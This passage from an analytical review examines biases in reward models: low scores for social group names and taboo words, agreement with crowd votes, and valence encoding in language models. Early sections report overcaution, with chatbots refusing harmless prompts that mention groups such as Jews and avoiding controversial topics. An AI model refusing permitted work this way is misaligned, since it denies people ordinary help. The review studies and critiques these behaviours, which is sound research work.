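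There is little direct evidence from preference data, and there seems to be no published count of how often group names appear in chosen and rejected replies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* used an automatic toxicity detector on a sample of Anthropic's public preference data and found that raters were more likely to reject the more toxic replies, though the scores of chosen and rejected replies overlapped heavily. That fits the explanation, but the detector may overestimate the toxicity of text that contains group names. The study also found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected replies. If that count is accurate, raters did not generally prefer refusals to replies that engaged with the request, unlike in the joke example.

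Finished chatbots sometimes refuse harmless prompts that mention a social group, a pattern that harmlessness training could produce. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The model refused 2.8% of the prompts in an entirely harmless test set.

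*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that how often chatbots refuse harmful requests depends on which group the request targets. Chatbots refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men, and requests about Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the lowest refusal rates. The chatbots have evidently learned to treat some group names as warning signs, but they may have learned this from example refusals rather than from a reward model.

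### Rarity, base models and controversial topics

Taboo words are rare in written text, and reward models tend to give rare words lower scores, so rarity could explain some of the low scores for slurs. It doesn't explain the low scores for "Jews", "Muslims" and "Asians" well, because these words are common in writing about news and history. Positive uses of these names may still be rare in preference data, but that is a version of the harmlessness explanation.

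The base model is a more serious alternative explanation, because internet text contains plenty of hostility towards minorities and a reward model could inherit some of those associations. The two models from the same developer allow a partial test, since they share preference data but have different base models. Both have many group names at the bottom of the sum ranking, which suggests that the shared data or training method plays a role. But ethnic groups dominate R-Gem-2B's list, while words for sexual orientation take up more of R-Lla-3B's, which suggests that the base model may also contribute.

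Christian and colleagues also added up the log probabilities that Google's Gemma language models gave each token for the "best" and "worst" prompts. Taboo words did not appear at the bottom of this ranking, which suggests that reward training puts them at the bottom of reward model rankings. The evidence is weak because the lowest-ranked tokens were mostly code and foreign word fragments that the models would almost never use to begin an answer, so a milder penalty on taboo words would not show up.

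Some models may have learned to avoid controversial subjects in general. S-Gem-27B-v0.2's bottom twenty for the sum includes "blacks" and "Caucasian", but also "minority", "racially" and "homophobic", which people often use to discuss prejudice. S-Lla-8B-v0.2's includes "Democrats" and "homosexuality". Hostility to gay people alone would not explain low scores for "homophobic" as an answer to both questions. General avoidance probably describes these two models better than prejudice against particular groups does, and it could plausibly result from harmlessness training. It can still do harm if it teaches chatbots to avoid mentioning some groups, which Christian and colleagues call "linguistic erasure".

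### Single words and whole replies

Studies of dialect show that single-word scores can be misleading. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on paired texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and in mainstream American English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts and often scored them lower than the mainstream versions.

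Elle (2026) found the opposite result for single words in *The Dialect Tax*, which tested ten reward models with almost the same "greatest thing" prompt that Christian and colleagues used. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens that appeared only in standard English, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This may have little to do with dialect, since "Calculate" is an especially poor answer to the question.

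Elle also gave the models whole reasoning problems in both varieties, with the same correct answer for both versions of a problem. Eight of the ten models had a significant average preference, but its direction depended on the task. Scores favoured standard English for algorithm problems (by 0.43) and dialect for planning problems (by 0.14). These gaps are hard to interpret because the dialect was in the question, and the scores being compared are therefore for different prompts.

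A low score for a group's name also doesn't mean that a reward model will give low scores to insults about the group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven earlier reward models on questions about stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The models scored the answers "The Christian", "The Muslim" and an equivalent of "unknown". Some tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, and others the noncommittal one.

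Researchers could test whether low scores for group names carry over to full replies by writing replies that differ only in the group they mention. For example, a prompt could ask for a short history of a neighbourhood, and the replies could describe a community founded by Jews, Germans or Quakers. A reward model without this bias should give all three versions similar scores if the prompt makes them equally plausible.

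### A regression with tabooness

No published study seems to have correlated reward scores with graded ratings of tabooness or offensiveness. The lists of extreme tokens can't replace one, because they leave out the thousands of words in between. A regression could test the main questions together:

reward = b₀ + b₁T + b₂O + b₃V + b₄V² + b₅A + b₆F + b₇P + b₈G + error

T is tabooness and O is offensiveness. V, A and F are valence, arousal and log word frequency, as in the arousal regression. P is 1 for nouns that refer to people, such as "teachers" or "Germans", and 0 for other words. G is 1 only for neutral names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups.

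If reward models penalise offensive words but not restricted ones like "sex", b₂ should be negative and b₁ close to zero. If they penalise all socially restricted words, b₁ should be negative as well. The coefficient b₈ compares group names with other nouns for people that are equally taboo, pleasant and common. A clearly negative b₈ would be evidence that the model penalises the names themselves.

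Researchers should fit the regression separately to average scores from positive and negative prompts. A negative b₈ is a problem for "the greatest thing ever" but desirable for "the worst thing ever", and combining the prompts would hide this difference.

Tabooness and offensiveness would be hard to separate because their ratings have a correlation of 0.71. This would make the standard errors of b₁ and b₂ about 1.4 times as large as if the two ratings were unrelated, even before counting their overlap with valence and arousal. A sample of 300 words would give about an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.16. Researchers would probably have to include words that the tokenizer splits to reach 300, since many taboo words are not single tokens.

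Existing norms contain many slurs but few neutral group names, so the group names would need new ratings. Because best-worst scores depend on the other words in the list, people should rate the group names, slurs and ordinary nouns together.

The regression would show whether reward models devalue group names but not why. One way to test the harmlessness explanation is to count how often each name appears only in the rejected reply and how often only in the chosen reply, then check whether the names with the highest ratios of rejected to chosen also have the lowest scores.

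A stronger test would be to train one copy of a reward model on all the pairs in a preference dataset and another without the pairs in which only the rejected reply names a group. Christian and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on two public datasets, with about 77,000 and 850,000 preference pairs, and released their code. If b₈ moved close to zero in the second copy, the preference data would be the main cause, but if it barely changed, the base model would be the likelier source.

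## Reward rankings against people's votes on the greatest thing

People's choices are a closer match to a reward model than their ratings of feeling are, because reward models learn from comparisons. Someone who picks gravity over sliced bread is making a comparison, whereas someone who rates "gravity" for valence is reporting a feeling about that word alone.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a large set of people's votes on EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items with pictures and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The items come from Wikipedia and range from "Love" to "Bike lane". Visitors can also ask for more context, skip a pair or add new items.

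By January 10, 2025, 12,515 users had cast 1,805,124 votes, or about 144 each. The paper gives the number of items as 7,530 in one place and 7,350 in another. Only 7,530 fits the reported average of 479.4 comparisons per item, since each vote compares two items.

The site turns votes into Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two items' ratings predicts how often voters will pick the higher-rated one. After each vote, the winner gains points and the loser loses points, with larger changes for more surprising results. The usual chess version makes its predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where about 174 Elo points equal one point of reward.

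Christian and colleagues had the same ten reward models score every item as a reply to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They dropped the request for a single word because the items average 2.1 words. They then converted the Elo ratings and the reward scores to ranks.

### How closely people and models agree

The average Kendall's τ between the voters' ranking and a model's was 0.29. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which here averages about 64.5%.

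| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and a model, average | 0.29 | 64.5% |
| Voters and the model that agreed least | 0.22 | 61% |
| Voters and the model that agreed most | 0.39 | 69.5% |
| Two different models, average | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| Voters and models, voters' top 100 items | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| Voters and models, voters' bottom 100 items | 0.08 | 54% |

A typical model orders more than a third of pairs differently from the voters and fewer than a quarter differently from another model, although shared developers and base models increase the agreement between models.

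The models at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard matched people's votes no better than lower-ranked models did. N-Gem-27B, in second place, had the lowest Spearman correlation with the votes (0.29), and S-Gem-27B-v0.2, in third, had the next lowest (0.33). R-Lla-3B, in 19th place, had by far the highest (0.54). R-Gem-2B reached only 0.36, despite sharing R-Lla-3B's preference data.

Noise in the votes accounts for some of the disagreement. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons, but "Penile injury" and the rapper "Mac Miller" appeared in only six each. An item with an even chance of winning each comparison has an 11% chance of winning at least five out of six, so the ranks of items with so few comparisons are unreliable.

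But noise in the Elo ratings is unlikely to be the main cause. For bell-shaped data, a τ of 0.29 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of sin(π × 0.29/2), or 0.44. Even if half the variance in the ratings were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation to 0.62 and τ to about 0.43, still below the 0.55 between models.

### The top 100 and the bottom 100

Christian and colleagues conclude that the models agree with people more about good things than about bad ones, because τ was 0.19 for the top 100 items and 0.08 for the bottom 100. They link this to the positive skew of reward scores.

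However, τ would be lower at both ends of the list even if the models were equally accurate throughout. Pairs that are far apart, such as "Water" and "Child abuse", are easy to order correctly and raise τ for the full list. Within the top 100, pairs are closer together, such as "Water" and "Information", the voters' second and third choices, so a small error is enough to reverse them.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 100 of 7,530 items have a standard deviation 0.32 times that of the full list. By the formula for selected cases, given earlier for the six-word example, the correlation would then fall from 0.44 to about 0.15, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.1. The result is the same for the bottom 100.

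The models therefore agree with voters on the worst items about as much as their overall agreement predicts. Their agreement on the best items is unusually good, but this may be chance, because the τ between two unrelated rankings of 100 items has a standard deviation of 0.07. Averaging over ten models reduces this uncertainty only somewhat, because the models resemble each other.

The same reasoning applies to Christian and colleagues' example. Voters ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most models ranked it substantially higher. An item in last place can only move up, so any disagreement about its rank would look like leniency. A model that ranked the Holocaust above ordinary neutral things such as "Bike lane" would be more worrying.

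### The largest disagreements

Christian and colleagues also report that reward models systematically undervalue nature, life and technology. Their evidence is a set of items that voters ranked near the top and the models ranked lower. Here too, some of the drop is inevitable. When two rankings agree only moderately, the items at the top of one will on average be lower on the other. For bell-shaped data, the expected average rank of an item is:

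N × Φ(−r × z / √(2 − r²))

N is the number of items, r is the correlation of 0.44, and z is the item's rank among voters, converted to standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. Φ gives the share of that curve below a given point. For "Universe", z is about 3.8 and the expected rank is about 800.

| Item | Voters' rank | Average model rank | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 | 800 |
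| Gravity | 7 | 320 | 1,150 |
| Breathing | 17 | 321 | 1,300 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 | 1,550 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 | 1,550 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 | 1,650 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 | 1,700 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 | 1,750 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 | 2,000 |

The models ranked "Universe", "Gravity", "Breathing" and "Technology" much higher than expected. A rank of 320 is still in the top 5% of the list. These items give little support to Christian and colleagues' suggestion that models may have blind spots about nature and the body because they learn from text alone. "Electronics" fell far below its expected rank, but one item out of 7,530 is weak evidence of a pattern.

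The evidence about sex is much stronger. Of the ten items that models ranked furthest below where voters did, nine are sexual acts, sexual interests or body parts, such as "Erection" and "Cleavage (breasts)". In a list this long, chance would produce a few very large gaps, but it would not make nearly all of them about one subject.

Wording seems to matter as well as subject. "Sex" and "Human sexual activity" mean almost the same thing. Voters ranked them 25 places apart, but the models ranked them almost 3,900 places apart, with "Sex" not far below its expected rank. "Human sexual activity" is a natural encyclopedia title but an odd reply to a question about the greatest thing ever. Titles with an explanation in brackets, like "Cleavage (breasts)", are even odder. A fair test would rewrite the titles as natural replies before scoring them.

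The tenth item is "Black people", which voters ranked in the top 3% and models ranked in the bottom 13%. The phrase is ordinary English, so awkward wording can't explain the gap. The gap fits the low scores for names of social groups in the single-word rankings, which harmlessness training may have caused. Comparing the ranks of other groups on the site would show whether the models score all such names low or only this one.

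The ten largest gaps in the other direction include the bands BTS and Boygenius, the wrestler CM Punk, the investor Charlie Munger and the footballer Johan Cruyff, all of which the models ranked far higher than voters did. Voters who have never heard of Boygenius will probably pick almost anything familiar over it, whereas much of the text about the band that a language model learns from was written by people who like it. The prompt may also have raised the athletes' rankings, since sports fans often argue about who is the "greatest ever".

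Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while voters placed it 59th. "Imagination" and "Compassion" each came first in one model, and voters put both in the top 75. R-Lla-8B ranked "Sports bra" first, while voters placed it 2,167th. F-Lla-8B-v0.1 gave first place to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and self-reference, which voters placed 3,997th.

A ranking can have a strange winner and still be reasonable elsewhere. R-Lla-8B's correlation with voters was 0.37, close to the average for the ten models. Large positive errors are most likely to show up at the top of a list of 7,530 scores. Errors there also do the most damage in training, because a chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highest.

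### What the voters were judging

The question "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't specify what to rank by. The voters' top five items were "Universe", "Water", "Information", "Knowledge" and "Love". Except for "Love", these look more like answers to "What matters most?" or "What could we least do without?" than to "What is the best thing?" The high rank of "Electronics" also makes more sense as a judgment of importance, since few people feel strongly about electronics but modern life depends on them.

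Most voters probably mixed importance with goodness, and different voters may have mixed them differently. The Holocaust is one of the most important events in modern history, but it came last, just below "Child pornography" and "Child abuse", so voters can't have been judging importance alone.

Researchers could check this by having the reward models score the same items as answers to "What is the most important thing ever?" If agreement with voters rose and "Electronics" moved up, part of the apparent disagreement would come from the question, and the τ of 0.29 would understate how well the models predict people's choices.

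The pictures could also have influenced the votes, whereas the reward models were given only the names. A striking photograph of a galaxy might help "Universe", and a photograph might raise or lower the votes for a sexual item.

The voters are not a representative sample either. They chose to visit the site and had no incentive to answer sincerely. Christian and colleagues had no data on individual users, so a few enthusiasts may have cast a large share of the votes. Some anonymous visitors may also have voted for a sexual act over a head of state as a joke. The votes are therefore a doubtful standard for the items with the largest gaps, although joke votes alone would be unlikely to lift "Human sexual activity" to 45th place if it received hundreds of votes.

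Another difference, even if every vote is sincere, is that the voters ranked things while the reward models scored replies. Someone can think that sex is one of the best things in life and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't bring it up unprompted. A low reward for "Human sexual activity" could accurately reflect that preference. The low reward for "Black people" is harder to defend this way, because few people would object to a chatbot mentioning Black people. The phrase would still be a strange answer to this question on its own, though.

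### Adding ratings of pleasantness

Valence norms could help distinguish between these explanations, but no published study seems to compare all three measures on the same items. Many of the items have no valence rating. The 2013 norms contain only single words, so they can't cover "Freedom of the press", and norms rarely include bands or footballers. Mohammad's 2025 lexicon would cover more of the list because it includes 10,000 phrases.

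For items that have ratings, the norms should sometimes match the voters' ranking better and sometimes the models'. All three measures put "love" near the top. "Electronics" is probably close to neutral in feeling, so valence would place it near the middle of the list, where the models put it. If so, only the voters rank it differently, presumably because they were judging importance.

Raters in the Dutch norms found some sexual words pleasant as well as taboo, so ranking by valence would probably put "Sex" closer to the voters' rank than to the models'. If votes and valence ratings match but rewards differ, the most likely reason is something specific to replies, such as a penalty for mentioning sex. If voters and models both ranked "surgery" fairly high but raters found the word unpleasant, valence would be a poor guide to what people consider great, because people can value things they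 don't enjoy thinking about.

The most useful number would be the partial correlation between rewards and votes, controlling for valence. If rewards and votes each correlated with valence at 0.60, controlling for it would reduce their correlation with each other from 0.44 to 0.13, and most of the models' success at predicting votes would come from scoring pleasant things highly. If rewards still correlated with valence at 0.60 but votes at only 0.30, the partial correlation would be 0.34, and the models would have learned a good deal about what people value beyond pleasantness.

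## How well language models match the ratings before reward training

A reward model could score pleasant words highly without having learned from human preferences which words are pleasant. The text used to train its base model contains plenty of clues about this. If the base model already encodes valence, reward training only has to connect the score to it. A high correlation with valence norms would then be weak evidence of how well the reward model had learned from its raters.

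Even simple methods can predict word ratings fairly well from text alone. In 2017, Geoff Hollis and his colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the 2013 norms from word2vec vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near each other. Word2vec learns these vectors without using human choices between replies. According to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, the predictions correlate at 0.81 for valence and 0.71 for arousal with Mohammad's 2018 ratings, which Hollis's team did not use for fitting.

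Researchers have tested newer models by asking them to rate words, by looking for valence and arousal in their internal activity, and by ranking words by their probability as an answer. Most of these models had already had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Instruction tuning often includes training on human preferences, so only some of the results strictly apply to models before reward training.

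### Models as raters

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Solar 10.7B rate the ANEW words in tasks modelled on the original human studies. Each model did every task 20 times, with some randomness in its answers. GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The models also rated pictures, and for one set of photographs GPT-4o's correlations were 0.89 and 0.81 respectively. The researchers dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter, so the word results may leave out some taboo words.

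An earlier test, from 2024, compared ChatGPT-4o with three sets of human norms, including the Glasgow norms, which Graham Scott and colleagues published in 2019.

| Ratings compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o and the 2013 norms | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Mohammad's 2018 norms | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-4o and the Glasgow norms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 2013 norms and Mohammad's 2018 norms | 0.86 | 0.68 |
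| 2013 norms and the Glasgow norms | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Mohammad's 2018 norms and the Glasgow norms | 0.90 | 0.54 |

ChatGPT-4o agreed with the human norms about as well as the norms agreed with each other. Some of this agreement could come from memorization, because the norms were public and may have been in its training data. The prompts also included a few example words for each end of the scale. New ratings of words that no published list covers would be a fairer test.

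Open models seem to match human ratings less well. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings from ten instruction-tuned models, covering more than 100,000 words and 14 kinds of rating. Each model's average correlation with human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67, though this average includes harder qualities such as humour.

To measure how much the models differed, Kriegmair and Wulff also split the variation in ratings into a part shared by all models, a part due to some models giving higher numbers in general, a part specific to how one model rates one word, and noise. The model-specific part was 4.8% for valence, the lowest of the 14, and 22.6% for arousal, the second highest. The models therefore agree more about which words are pleasant than about which are exciting.

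The prompts may have widened that gap. For arousal, 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, as in the original 2013 instructions, and a model could easily reverse that scale for some words. For valence, the models answered two simpler questions, how positive the word was and how negative it was.

Ogg and colleagues found that repeated ratings from one model had a lower standard deviation than ratings from different people on every scale. This is unsurprising, because 20 runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people. ChatGPT-4o's arousal ratings were more spread out across words than those in the 2013 norms, so low variation between runs doesn't mean that a model gives different words similar ratings.

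The narrow spread matters most for words people disagree about, such as the sexual words that men tended to rate as more pleasant than women did. Repeated runs of one model would probably miss most of that disagreement, and a reward model can't show any of it because it gives each reply a single score.

### Valence and arousal inside the models

A language model represents each word it processes as a list of numbers, called activations, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If pleasant words lie further along some direction in that space than unpleasant ones, researchers can measure each word's position along it and compare the positions with human ratings. This also works on base models because it doesn't require the model to follow instructions.

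Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. They took a collection of 211,225 texts labelled with emotions, averaged the activations for each of 27 emotions, and subtracted the average for neutral texts.
2. They asked the model to rate the names of the 27 emotions for valence and arousal.
3. They used regression to find the directions that best matched those ratings.
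4. They measured the positions of 44,728 words from Mohammad's 2025 lexicon along the two directions.

The positions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each measured in the model layer where the correlation was highest.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is already a chatbot, so this result can't show which stage of training produced the match. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes. Two of those sizes, 2B and 27B, underlie four of the ten reward models in the 2025 study. Hollowell ran stories about 171 emotions through each model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and found the two dimensions along which the emotions varied most. The first matched valence and the second matched arousal, judging by human ratings of 45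 emotion words from 1977:

| Gemma 2 size | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 27B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Nearly all of the match with valence was there before instruction tuning. Tuning raised it by about 0.06 on average and lowered the match with arousal by about 0.08. Neither change was significant in the test Hollowell had planned, though a more sensitive test suggested both were real.

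The fixed vector that the model looks up for each token, before any other processing, already contains some information about valence. Averages of these vectors over the stories correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51. The correlations for arousal were only 0.12 to 0.18 and not significant.

This is the best evidence that valence comes from pretraining, but it covers only 45 words, all for emotions. Valence is central to the meaning of such words, so the match could be weaker for words like "surgery" or "electronics". The arousal figures are also sensitive to the choice of layer. In the 2B base model, moving up one layer raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66.

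*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar results for valence in other models, with correlations of 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 for Apertus-8B. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tracked one model and found that its representation of anger looked like noise until about 48% of the way through pretraining. Models therefore seem to pick up emotional meaning gradually as they learn to predict text.

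### From encoding valence to choosing by it

A model can encode valence without preferring pleasant things. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested encoding and preference separately in OLMo-2-32B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Berg and Kaiser gave the model descriptions of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While it processed the text about one zone, they pushed its activations towards positive or negative valence. They then stopped pushing and asked it to choose a zone.

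The valence direction barely changed between the base model and the finished chatbot, but its influence on choices grew. That influence was nearly absent in the base model, still small after training on example replies, and close to full strength after direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferences between replies without a separate reward model.

If reward training works the same way, the base model already contains the information about which words are pleasant, and the reward model learns from human preferences to use it. Its agreement with valence norms would then come partly from learning from people.

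A simpler explanation for the base model's weak response is that base models aren't trained to answer questions. The OLMo base model's choices also depended little on how pleasant the visible descriptions were, so it may not have treated the final question as a choice.

### Why arousal matches less well

Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words don't provide. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who rated the words had no context either, and word2vec vectors were enough to predict their average arousal ratings fairly well.

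People also disagree more about arousal than about valence when they rate whole texts. For *REGARD* (2026), Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues had three people rate each of 300 chatbot replies in Russian. The raters' agreement was 0.53 for valence and 0.28 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two language models scored a larger set of replies, and their scores correlated at 0.89 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. *VIBE* (2026) reports average correlations between human annotators of 0.80 for valence and 0.50 for arousal.

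Noise in the human ratings explains some of the gap between valence and arousal. ChatGPT-4o's ratings correlated with the 2013 norms at 0.90 for valence and 0.74 for arousal. Correcting for the reliability of the averages across all human raters raises these correlations to about 0.92 and 0.82, which shrinks the gap from 0.16 to 0.10.

Arousal is also harder to locate inside a model. Sun and colleagues found that the main dimension of variation among the 27 emotions correlated with valence at up to 0.89, whereas no single dimension correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several dimensions raised the correlation with arousal to 0.87. But a direction fitted to 27 emotion names may poorly predict the arousal of words like "siesta" and "homicide", so the correlation of 0.23 across the full lexicon probably understates how much the model encodes about arousal.

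Valence is more prominent than arousal in the base model, so reward training could probably connect the reward score to valence with fewer comparisons than it would need for arousal.

### The probability of each word as an answer

The third test most closely resembles exhaustive token search. In an appendix to their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues gave the "greatest", "best" and "worst" prompts to five base and five instruction-tuned Gemma models from Google. They ranked every token by its log probability as the first token of the answer.

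For the "greatest thing" prompt, "The" came first in five models and "Love" in the other five. "Love" came first in only one base model, Gemma 2 27B, whose top twenty also included "Pizza", "God" and "Chocolate". "I", "Well" and "What" ranked high in several models because they often begin sentences. A model that gives "The" a high probability may be about to write "The greatest thing ever is love", so these rankings are a poor measure of how good each word is as a complete answer.

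Subtracting a word's log probability for the "worst" prompt from its log probability for the "best" prompt removes much of this problem. If "The" has a probability of 20% for both prompts, the difference is 0. If "joy" has a probability of 1% for "best" and 0.001% for "worst", the difference is ln(1,000), or 6.9.

In the larger Gemma 2 models, the ranking begins to look like a valence scale, even without instruction tuning. The base 9B model ranks "awesome", "happiness" and "overjoyed" at the top and "horrific", "dreadful" and "worst" at the bottom. The base 27B model has "Happiness" and "Sunshine" at one end and "atrocities", "genocide" and "cruelty" at the other, along with unrelated items such as "wireless" and some code. The list from the instruction-tuned 27B model is cleaner, running from "Happiness" and "Love" to "War" and "suffering".

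The older Gemma 7B base model shows almost no such pattern, and its lists are mostly foreign words and code. This may be because log probabilities exaggerate small differences between very unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in ten million for "best" and one in a billion for "worst" has a log probability difference of 4.6, though the model would almost never use it for either. Keeping only rated words would remove most of the foreign words and code and make it possible to calculate a correlation with valence, which the appendix does not report.

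These lists fit the idea that valence comes from pretraining. So does the finding in Christian and colleagues' 2026 study that pretrained models already differ in the probabilities they give to words about agency and communion.

### Whether the penalty on taboo words comes later

Even if valence comes from pretraining, the penalty on taboo words could come from reward training. The Gemma models provide only weak evidence for this. Taboo words do not appear at the bottom of their sum ranking, but code and foreign word fragments fill those places and could hide a penalty.

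The five tuned Gemma models add another reason for doubt. If preference training creates the penalty, they should show it, but taboo words are missing from the bottom of their lists too.

The top of the ranking also separates language models from reward models less clearly than the appendix suggests. Christian and colleagues write that flexible answers like "Depends" do not appear at the top for language models, but their table lists "Depends" among the top twenty for the tuned Gemma 2 27B.

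One small clue supports the idea of a later penalty, but it appears in only one of the five base models, the original Gemma 2B. When tokens are ranked by the difference between "best" and "worst", this model's bottom twenty include "Rape" twice, near "Violence" and "Genocide". The base model therefore seems to rank rape among terrible things, whereas reward models score it more as something to avoid mentioning.

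Pretraining seems to provide some information about which words are taboo. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, studied RoBERTa, an older model with no reward training. They sorted its fixed token vectors into 200 clusters and checked whether the words in each had unusual ratings. They found 27 such clusters for valence and six for tabooness, but discounted two of the six taboo clusters because each contained only one word with a tabooness rating.

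The number for tabooness is smaller partly because only 1,085 tokens had tabooness ratings, compared with 8,751 that had valence ratings. Three of the remaining clusters were mainly about medicine, sex and violent events, so they may reflect topic more than tabooness. Still, reward training may only have to lower the scores of taboo words, not teach a model which words are taboo.

A better test would compare taboo words with other words that are equally common and pleasant, in both a base model and a reward model built on it. The penalty would come from reward training if the taboo words ranked lower only in the reward model, but at least part of it would predate that training if they already ranked lower in the base model.

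## Where a reward model's word preferences come from

Reward models built on Meta's Llama give relatively high scores to words about agency, which covers individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favor words about communion, which covers bonds with other people. The terms agency and communion go back to a 1966 book by David Bakan, and psychologists often call the pair the Big Two.

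Christian and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in the same ten reward models they had studied in 2025, six based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. When a prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success", "skills" and "capability" higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love", "friends" and "relationships" higher. When a prompt asked for something bad, both differences reversed.

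The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks follow bell curves, a result picked at random from the higher family would rank above one from the other family about 62% of the time, so the families overlap a lot.

The difference is also only relative, because both groups of models scored more communion than agency tokens highly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens that both vocabularies share, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33. Several of these tokens may be spellings of "love".

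Christian and colleagues seem to have ranked the listed words only against each other. In such a ranking, moving agency words up pushes communion words down, so the agency and communion results are nearly a single result.

The main text gives the number of words as 263, but according to an appendix, this analysis used 162 nouns. Nouns suit the question best, but they may not be the best test of agency, because people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns (Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz, 2023, *Verbs are associated with agency*). Christian and colleagues reanalysed their 2025 scores with verbs and adjectives included and saw the same trends, but with two prompts they had too little data for a significance test.

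### Moral words

The 2026 study repeated the analysis with the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, a word list based on a theory that people's moral judgments rest on the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The list has words for the virtues and vices of each foundation. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* gives "compassion" and "brutality" as examples for care, and "duty" and "overthrowing" for authority.

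| Foundation | Ranked higher for "good" prompts by | Ranked higher for "bad" prompts by |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | no significant difference |
| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |

Only care reversed between the two prompts as agency and communion did. The other results are harder to read as differences in values. A model that ranks "obedience" high as both the greatest and the worst thing ever doesn't necessarily value obedience. In the simple model used earlier for taboo words, a difference that stays the same under both prompts points to a word's acceptability as an answer, not its value. Llama-based models may score authority words as better replies whether the question asks for the greatest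 or the worst thing.

It is also unclear which moral words the analysis covered. According to an appendix, the analysis focused on virtues, but the main text reports 2,040 words. The dictionary has ten lists of virtues and vices with about 210 words each, so 2,040 is close to the whole dictionary. If the analysis included vices, a high rank for "care" words could partly reflect words like "brutality".

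Several p-values in these comparisons are below 0.001, but a test that shuffled the family labels among whole models could not give a p-value below about 0.005, because there are only 210 ways to divide ten models into groups of six and four. The tests must therefore have counted results from different prompts as separate observations, although many of the prompts are close paraphrases. They show that the differences hold across wordings, but are weaker evidence that the differences hold for other Llama-based and Gemma-based models. Size also complicates the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

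### Word lists made by experts

The agency, communion and moral lists, unlike affective norms, come from experts who decided whether each word belonged to a category. A word is either on the list or not, so "love" and "neighbors" count equally as communion words.

Researchers have validated these lists mainly on longer texts. Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The big two dictionaries*, checked the agency and communion lists against related word categories and people's ratings, then applied the lists to job advertisements. Ads for male-dominated jobs contained more agency words than communion words, and ads for female-dominated jobs showed the opposite pattern. According to Provalis Research's *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, the moral dictionary's makers asked more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write short essays, each about one foundation, and counted how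 often words from each list appeared. A few badly chosen words do little harm in that kind of test because they are rare in any one essay, but in a ranking of single words they count as much as well-chosen ones.

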